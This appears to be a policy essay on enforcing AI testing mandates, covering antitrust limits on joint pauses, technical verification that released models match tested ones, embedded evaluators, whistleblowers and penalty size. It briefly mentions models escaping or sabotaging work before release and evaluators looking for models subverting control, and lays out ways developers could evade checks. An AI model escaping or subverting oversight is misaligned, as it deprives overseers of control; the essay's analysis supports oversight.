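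Joint technical standards usually get the more lenient treatment because they can help buyers compare products, but they are open to abuse. In 1980 steel producers recruited people to join an American fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic tubing for electrical wiring, and they won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to exempt this campaign from antitrust law. AI developers could probably lawfully agree on a common test of whether models help people make biological weapons, if any company could use the test and its design did not favour one company's models. An agreement not to release any new model before November would be much riskier legally.

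A middle option is for each company to agree to hold back its own system until it passes a common test. This restricts releases, but the companies do not choose a shared date, and one company's failure does not stop the others from releasing theirs. A court would probably be more sympathetic to this agreement than to a joint pause, though no company could be sure.

Companies cannot count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people outside any transaction. But a company that guessed wrong could face years of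 litigation and pay three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to. Developers would do better to defend a common test by showing that it gives buyers reliable information, which helps competition.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bans agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production or technical development. Companies can defend an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A safer product can count as an improvement, so European law may be more open than American law to safety arguments.

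Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a joint standard is generally acceptable if anyone can take part in an open process for setting it, companies can obtain it on fair terms, and compliance is voluntary. A testing pact would have to bind companies to solve the incentive problem, and it would then lose this assurance.

### Two cases against carmakers

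In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had agreed to share patents and research on devices that reduce smog, which looked like cooperation in the public interest. The government alleged that they had also agreed that none would install such a device before the others. It said that in 1964 they tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models, although they could have fitted them to the 1966 models. The companies settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations.

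The European Commission reached a full decision in a similar case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings for more than five years about AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and assured each other that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without fixing prices or dividing markets.

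The Commission accepted the carmakers' joint work on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and on quality standards for the liquid. The same meetings could therefore produce both lawful standards and an illegal agreement to do no better than the minimum.

AI developers would be delaying a risky product, whereas the carmakers were accused of delaying a safety device or agreeing not to use one fully. That makes an AI agreement easier to defend morally, but it could still limit safety efforts if developers also agreed not to run harder tests than the agreed set, hire a stricter evaluator or publish more results than the others. A pact should therefore set only minimum requirements and state that every member is free to test more, wait longer and publish more.

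### Four ways to pause together

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers are notified and pause similar work. They then investigate the ability, add precautions, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, and the legal risk depends mainly on what obliges each company to pause. The last column follows Felstead's analysis of American law.

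| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides to, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | It has promised the other developers | High, with a risk of per se illegality |
| Mutual auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that tests all the developers' models | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still serious |
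| Legal requirement | A statute obliges it to | Largely removed, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Voluntary pausing is legally safe but does not solve the incentive problem. Using a mutual auditor would have an effect much like a joint restriction if a failed test at one company stopped work at another, even though each company signs only with the auditor and so seems to avoid an agreement with its competitors.

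Felstead notes that a pause needs firm commitments, notices, verification and consequences for cheating, but that a prosecutor would use these same features to prove that an illegal agreement existed. They overlap because, in the repeated game, price cartels and safety agreements hold together in the same way, with each member watching for cheats and punishing them.

A testing pact could avoid some of this conflict by leaving out the shared pause. One auditor could run the same tests on every company's models and publish the results, while each company decided alone what to do next. Customers, insurers and governments could then pressure a company that released a model after a bad result. This would be weaker than a joint pause, but it would show more clearly than today's arrangements which companies test properly.

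### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wanted the US government to give frontier developers a waiver from antitrust restrictions. Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The two positions are compatible, because no company needs a waiver to test its own models or admit an outside evaluator. Companies can even do some joint work without one. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety tests they had run on each other's public models. A waiver matters more for agreements between developers about when to release new models.

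Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) uses the example of several companies that might be willing to give the government more than the 30 days' early access in the June executive order. Each would fear losing ground to rivals by doing so alone, but if they agreed to do it together, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output.

There is some evidence that this fear affects behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has discussed how to identify distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. But its executive director testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter it, even though they all want to stop it. Neither Felstead nor Just Security cites a case in which an authority punished AI developers for cooperating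 on safety, so the companies may be more cautious than the law requires.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would be setting the standards and speed limits for everyone. He argued that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology while exempt from antitrust law. Gomez has an interest in the matter, because Cohere competes with those companies and would suffer if they wrote the rules to suit themselves, but his objection could still be right.

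Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

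Official guidance would be a more modest solution. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, which they accepted until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). By August they had issued nothing on AI security. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan, but getting one often takes months, according to Just Security.

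Most of the antitrust experts who contributed anonymously in November to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or faster review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. In 2014 the agencies reassured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks, yet enough doubt remained that Congress passed a specific exemption the following year.

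The main bill on the subject follows that precedent. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks, including weapons and loss of control, and agree to delay or limit the release, development or testing of AI. The provision on testing would let companies jointly suspend a dangerous test of the kind that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

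Under the bill's safeguards, companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to notify the department in writing, describing the risk and the planned restriction.

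They would not have to wait for an answer, however, and the department would have to keep the notice secret. The bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. Its provision on sharing information explicitly rules out price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts, but its provision on joint delays does not. Just Security, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, considers abuse highly unlikely because of the burden of proof. Even so, a public notice, a fixed end date and a right for any developer to join on equal terms would answer much of Gomez's objection without making a genuine safety agreement much harder.

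Supporters have also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year. Representative Bob Latta offered a similar one in the House, again including joint delays. None of these would protect companies from European law, which applies to agreements that affect the European market wherever the companies are based. Developers with a US exemption could therefore be free to agree on a delay at home and still face European fines of up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue.

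A law requiring every developer to test would avoid most of these difficulties. Companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement among themselves, and a careful developer would not have to rely on its rivals' goodwill. Developers can also campaign for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly asking the government to legislate, provided the request is genuine.

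## How could anyone check that the released system is the one that was tested?

A testing rule deters cheating only if someone is likely to notice it. A developer could test one model and release another, make the tests easier, publish only the best results, hide a model from the regulator, or start using a model before the tests are finished. A developer's claim to have complied therefore needs separate evidence on each of these five points.

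| Claim | Evidence available now | Evidence still in development |
|---|---|---|
| The released system is the tested one | Fingerprints of the weights, spot checks, statistical tests | Signed reports from every server, cryptographic proofs |
| The developer ran the tests as specified | An evaluator who runs or watches them | Tests of frontier models in secure hardware |
| It reported the results in full | Evaluators who can publish, whistleblowers | A log that records every test run |
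| It declared every covered system | Inspections, company records, whistleblowers | Accounting for the work of every large group of AI chips |
| It did not put the system to forbidden use before testing | Usage logs, interviews, resident evaluators | Hardware that runs only approved models |

Much of the research on this subject concerns treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking. Three rely on equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also assumes that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat.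 A regulator can demand records from a company in its own country and question its employees, so some methods that would fail against a rival state may be good enough at home.

### Fingerprints and random checks

The basic tool for matching two models is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one number in the weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The hash does not reveal the weights. The evaluator calculates the hash of the weights it tested and registers it with the regulator. Anyone who later has access to the released weights, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

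Most frontier models run on servers that outsiders cannot inspect, and a dishonest developer could program a server to send back the registered string. Attestation addresses this problem with a cryptographically signed statement from the hardware about which program or model it is running. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. When the server starts, the chip records a fingerprint of the software that loads. That software calculates the fingerprint of the weights, and the chip signs both. An inspector can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the fingerprints with the registered ones.

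The regulator would not have to check every server. If a share q of the servers run something else, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of a developer's servers run an unregistered model, a regulator who checks 60 servers at random has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, of finding at least one of them. Sixty checks work about as well for 100,000 servers as for 5,000. But if only 1 per cent of the servers run an unregistered model, 60 checks have a 45 per cent chance of finding one, and the regulator would need about 300 checks to raise that to 95 per cent.

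These figures apply if the regulator chooses which servers to check, gives no warning and can trust what it reads from them. A developer with an hour's notice might load the registered model on every server. Because a server can switch models quickly, the regulator should also check at random times.

Even with those precautions, checking the fingerprint of the main weights file misses a lot.

| Change after the test | What the check finds | What the regulator would need |
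|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) | A mismatch if the developer alters the main file, but nothing if it adds the new weights in a separate file | Fingerprints of every file the server loads |
| A compressed version | A mismatch, whether or not the model behaves differently | A test of each version the developer plans to use |
| New tools or instructions | Nothing | A fingerprint of the whole candidate system |
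| An undeclared data centre | Nothing, because its servers are not on the list | A way to account for the developer's chips |

Developers routinely compress models by storing weights with less precision to save memory, which changes the fingerprint even when the model's behaviour hardly changes. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes compressing the model inside secure hardware, which signs a statement that the smaller file came from the larger one. The statement proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. In the paper's trial, a compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one, although the two also differed in how much text they could take in at once.

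New tools are a bigger problem, because the software around a model can greatly change how often it does something dangerous, as OpenAI's tests with ExploitGym showed. A fingerprint should therefore cover not only the weights but also the instructions, filters and tools. But developers adjust these all the time, and every small correction would produce a mismatch. A workable rule would require developers to log every change and specify which kinds need a new test, especially adding internet access or removing a filter.

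### Checking from the outside

An auditor can also look for a substitute model by sending questions through the public interface and studying the replies. This doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but it is easy to defeat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to catch a provider that secretly swaps in a cheaper model. In earlier research, programs that recognise a model by its style had told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. In the 2025 tests, they did no better than guessing at telling a model from a compressed version of itself. Asking the model for its name also worked badly, because a provider can instruct it to give a different one.

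A provider could also recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the tested model. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each word are better evidence of which model is answering than the words alone, but several providers, including Anthropic, did not release those probabilities in early 2025.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a more sensitive test that needs only the text of the replies. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs a genuine copy of the model to calculate how surprising each reply is. For each token (a word or part of a word), the surprise sₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gave it. The auditor subtracts the surprise that the model would be expected to produce, Hₜ, adds up the differences over the reply, and divides by their standard deviation:

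z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here σₜ² is the variance of the surprise at each token. Most replies from the genuine model should have a z near 0. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift the z values of all the replies together, so the auditor corrects for that shift and then counts the replies with a z above 3. If there are too many, some of them probably came from another model.

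When a substitute model wrote 10 per cent of the replies, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time, and an audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. But in one combination, it never detected the previous release of the same model when that release wrote 10 per cent of the replies, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time when it wrote a quarter. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, because a developer evading a mandate would probably release a model closely related to the tested one. The auditor also needs its own copy of the weights, which frontier developers are reluctant to hand over. Such a test is best used to decide which developers to inspect.

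A cryptographic proof would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system based on zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that a calculation was done correctly. Someone else can check such a proof without repeating the calculation or seeing its secret inputs. The developer commits to a particular set of weights and can then prove that those weights produced a given reply. Unlike attestation, this does not require trusting a chip manufacturer.

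*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for proving a reply. No company would prove every reply with that overhead, but a regulator could ask for proof of one reply in 10,000, chosen after the developer has sent it. That would add about 1 per cent to the computing bill. Since the developer could not predict which replies it would have to prove, it would have to use the committed model for nearly all of them. Someone would still need to show that the committed weights were the ones the evaluator had tested.

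### Testing without sharing secrets

The simplest way to make sure a developer runs the right tests is to have an evaluator run them. But the developer does not want its weights to leak, and the evaluator does not want to reveal the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model on the answers.

Secure hardware offers a way around this. Some chips can create an enclave, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Unlike a sandbox, which keeps the model in, an enclave keeps people away from the model and the test. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol works as follows:

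1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement identifying both.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the statement. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions and test program.
3. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test in a sandbox and produces one overall result.
4. The chip signs a record linking the result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test program, and the enclave sends the record to a public log.
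5. After release, another enclave loads the model, compares its fingerprint with the log, and stops if they differ. Each reply to a user can carry a signed statement that it came from the tested model.

The method works on a small scale. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small open-weight model, in an enclave on Amazon's servers. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors, and the researchers expected an overhead of around five times with AI chips that support enclaves. In 2025, however, those chips could not protect a model spread across several chips, and frontier models are too large to run on one.

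This protocol suits a fixed list of questions better than the tests that now matter most. In a cybersecurity test, an agent may work for many hours on a simulated network of machines, and the enclave would have to contain or control all of them. Because the protocol produces only one overall result, the evaluator also can't read the transcripts, which testers use to find setup errors and cheating. The enclave could send the transcripts to the evaluator, but they might expose how the developer's model reasons. A signed record of which test ran also wouldn't show that the test was any good. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation may be too immature to establish many important properties of AI systems, even if the security problems are solved.

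A genuine test record can also mislead if the developer leaves out the records of other runs. If a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that runs the test ten times has an 89 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the chip will have signed that result. The owner of the machine could also cut off a run that was going badly before the result left the enclave. To prevent this, the log should record the start of every run, and the regulator should count a missing result as a failure unless the developer can explain it. Existing software could keep such a log for official tests. The log would not show what a developer had learned from private tests on other machines, so full reporting also depends on people inside the company.

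### Looking for models that nobody declared

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and usually months of work, so a regulator that cannot see an undeclared model can look for the chips instead, in four steps.

Inspectors first have to know where the AI chips are. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips through their narrow supply chain over searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately. Chips could eventually report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

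In compute accounting, each data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done. A verifier checks the record by repeating small parts of the work on a computer that both sides trust. Network taps or power meters can provide a separate estimate of the total computing that took place. If the verified work accounts for nearly all of that total, too little remains for a secret training run.

The verifier has to account for very close to all of a developer's chip-hours. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the verifier can account for 97 per cent of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the remaining 2.16 million chip-hours are enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but four months of such gaps would be enough to train a model above it.

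Developers could also split the training between smaller sites. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have a fast internal network and a link to the outside that is fast enough for answering users but too slow for joining a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. A more basic limit of compute accounting is that a developer can fine-tune an existing model into a more dangerous one with far less computing power, which would easily fit into the unexplained hours.

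None of these methods is ready for use against anyone determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems at every stage, including how to detect code and data written to fool a verifier who repeats only part of the work. Under a national mandate covering a handful of companies, ordinary investigation would probably find most undeclared models sooner, because a large training run involves many employees and leaves behind contracts, electricity bills and internal messages.

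### Use before the tests are finished

A model can escape or sabotage work before its release, so a mandate might restrict internal use. The regulator would then have to know what the developer's staff were using the model for. Compute accounting is little help with this, because a chip uses about the same power whether the model is answering an evaluator's question or writing code for its successor.

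A developer could keep the weights in one secure data centre and make every request pass through a gateway. The gateway would accept requests only from the testing team until the log listed the model's fingerprint with a completed test. Companies could build this with existing software, and the gateway would record who used the model and when. But the developer would control the gateway, so an outsider would have to check that no other route led to the weights. Someone could also use a testing account for ordinary work, and only the content of the requests would reveal it.

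The behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion began during training, which is why Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside evaluators who work inside the company during development. Apollo Research tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, so it stands to benefit if more evaluators get access.

### Evaluators inside the company

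Resident evaluators can help check all five claims. They can watch the developer calculate a fingerprint, compare test records with published results, ask what a group of chips is doing, and notice if staff are using a model nobody has mentioned. Huamani and Chan reported that in September 2026, Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised resident evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access".

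Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received equipment and office space, and that Anthropic kept the right to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports.

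That right has already made a difference. A METR team had been at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and conducted around fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which is an improvement on a company's own summary,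 but they cannot check the reasoning.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, "with scoped rules of access". The team will look for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them during training, testing and internal use.

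*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the terms between OpenAI and Apollo. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule on information from employees could matter a great deal for detecting violations, because an employee's remark may be the first sign of an undeclared model.

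Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI limits each team to particular questions and materials. He adds that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like contract work than an independent assessment. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord.

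The details of the contracts are not the only reason to doubt evaluators' independence. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish their commitments, outside auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its study but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator whose work depends on access to a company's models still has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

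Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if the company disregards their findings when it makes decisions. A law could partly address this by giving evaluators a right of entry for a fixed term, which the developer could not cut short after a bad report. It could also give these teams the narrower task of comparing the fingerprints of the tested and released models, which someone with access like an employee's could do in an afternoon. So far, their work has concentrated on how models behave and how fast research is moving.

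### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees may know about a violation long before any inspector does. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but note that the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose that each person who knows about an undeclared model has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 64 per cent if 50 people know (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and about 10 per cent if only five do. This calculation treats their decisions as independent, which they are not, because a single event can frighten everyone at once.

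OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, may have had that effect. The news became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules on confidential information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not disclose the specific reasons or link them to METR or the Hugging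 Face investigation.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that the reason for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had received this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and believed OpenAI had dismissed the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

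Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the evidence that OpenAI says it has. Neither account describes a report to a regulator, so this is not a standard whistleblowing case. It matters for verification because Korbak's job was to deal with an outside evaluator, and he says he was dismissed over how he did it. If other employees believe him, they may tell evaluators less, whether or not he is right. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help honest employees whichever account is true. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but it has not ended that work. METR was among the assessors it signed up in November.

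*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. A company's promise is weak protection when the company is the subject of the complaint. A mandate should give employees a confidential channel to the regulator and let them use it without the company's permission, even to disclose trade secrets. The channel should be narrow and closed to the public, as Baker and colleagues recommend, so that companies have less reason to fear their secrets will reach competitors.

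### Secrets, theft, cost and missing hardware

Nearly every method risks exposing trade secrets. The records that would show whether a developer had hidden a training run would also show how it trains its models, which a rival could use. One answer is to have government inspectors check the records under a duty of confidentiality. The other is to have a machine check them and release only the conclusion, as an enclave does, but then everyone has to trust the machine.

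Checking can also make theft easier. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, and each extra copy, server or visitor's laptop gives a thief another chance to do so. Schnabl and colleagues note that running the same test on secure hardware from several manufacturers avoids relying on any one of them for an honest result, but a single faulty chip would be enough to leak the weights. Evaluators should therefore work on the developer's premises where they can, and take away fingerprints and results instead of copies of the model.

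Cost is less of an obstacle than the overheads suggest, because a regulator can use the expensive methods on small random samples. Fingerprints and change logs are very cheap, and a resident team of six is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing. The main expense would be fitting new monitoring equipment to large data centres or replacing chips that are not secure enough.

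Much of that equipment doesn't exist yet. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one type of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and check its computations, could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed the design and manufacture of suitable network taps, sensors and tamper-proof enclosures as work to be done. They expect cheaters to be able to get around the hardware-based layers until there is substantial progress. They also warn that some of these mechanisms could be used to shut chips down as well as monitor them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

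A mandate that started in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on people. A regulator could require developers to register fingerprints, log every change to a released system, admit inspectors without notice and host evaluators whom they cannot dismiss. These measures would probably catch a company that swapped models carelessly or on a large scale. A small group of insiders who controlled the records and told no one else could still swap models undetected.

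## What would make a developer obey a testing mandate?

Detecting a violation deters a developer only if the punishment costs more than the violation was worth. A company that cares only about money will run the required tests when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that a regulator catches and punishes it, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from skipping the tests.

Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of how large G can be. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise daily revenue by a tenth and testing would delay its release by ten days. Before costs, the company would gain about $185 million by skipping the tests. If it had an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $370 million to deter it.

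### Fines worth minutes of revenue

The American state laws come nowhere near that figure.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 8 or 23 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 | $3 million for repeated violations | About 23 minutes |
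| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | About 11 days at the latest quarter's rate |

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the attorney general to sue for the fine and bases its size on the severity of the violation. Even at the maximum fine, a developer would have to commit 185 violations before the fines matched the gain in the example.

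The EU's fine looks much more serious, at about $2 billion, but the Act bases it on revenue from the preceding financial year, which lowers it for fast-growing companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Three per cent of a year's revenue at that rate is $168 million, so even a fine that was sure to be imposed would be slightly smaller than the gain in the example. Lawmakers could fix this by basing the fine on the latest quarter's revenue. Anthropic proposes penalties that scale with global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

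None of these laws appears to have produced a fine yet. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Small fines may still have some effect, because a company that breaks a safety law could lose customers and staff.

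### Tools that cost more than a fine

An order that takes a model off the market also takes away the income from it. If B is the income that the developer loses this way, the condition becomes:

p × (F + B) > G

Under the same assumptions, keeping the new model off the market for 18 days would cost Anthropic about $333 million, or 333 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Governments have several tools that can keep a model off the market, along with some slower ones.

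| Tool | Who holds it | How fast it acts | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking power | The European Commission; the US Commerce Department, through export controls | Within hours under export controls | Anyone who already has the weights |
| Court order | Courts, usually at a government's request | Months, or days in an emergency | Developers with no business in the country |
| Market access | The government of each market | Quickly, once a law exists | People who download models from abroad |
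| Government purchasing | Government departments | When they sign, renew or end a contract | Developers that don't sell to the government |
| Conditions on chips and cloud computing | Export authorities and, if a law requires it, cloud companies | At once for new chips and rented computing | Developers that already own enough chips |
| Liability | Injured people and the courts | Years | Developers that cannot pay for the harm |
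| Insurance | Insurers | Usually once a year, at renewal | Developers that can go without cover |

California's case against OpenAI suggests how slow the courts can be. The Hugging Face intrusion became public in July 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. Under the old legal doctrine of public nuisance, a court can order a company to stop conduct that endangers the public at large. The suit could therefore lead to more than a fine, but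 a final judgment may be years away.

EU law can bind American developers because they want to sell to European customers. A small country has less influence because a developer might stop selling there to avoid the tests.

Government purchasing is easier to use because an agency can change suppliers without a new law. A US memorandum of 6 June 2026 lets the government end contracts with technology suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with government policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But a government can also use its contracts to punish conduct unrelated to testing. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous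 warfare.

Cloud companies could refuse to run a model without proof of testing. CSIS notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers as well as developers. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models while developing their own, so a law would have to stop them from using the check to delay a rival.

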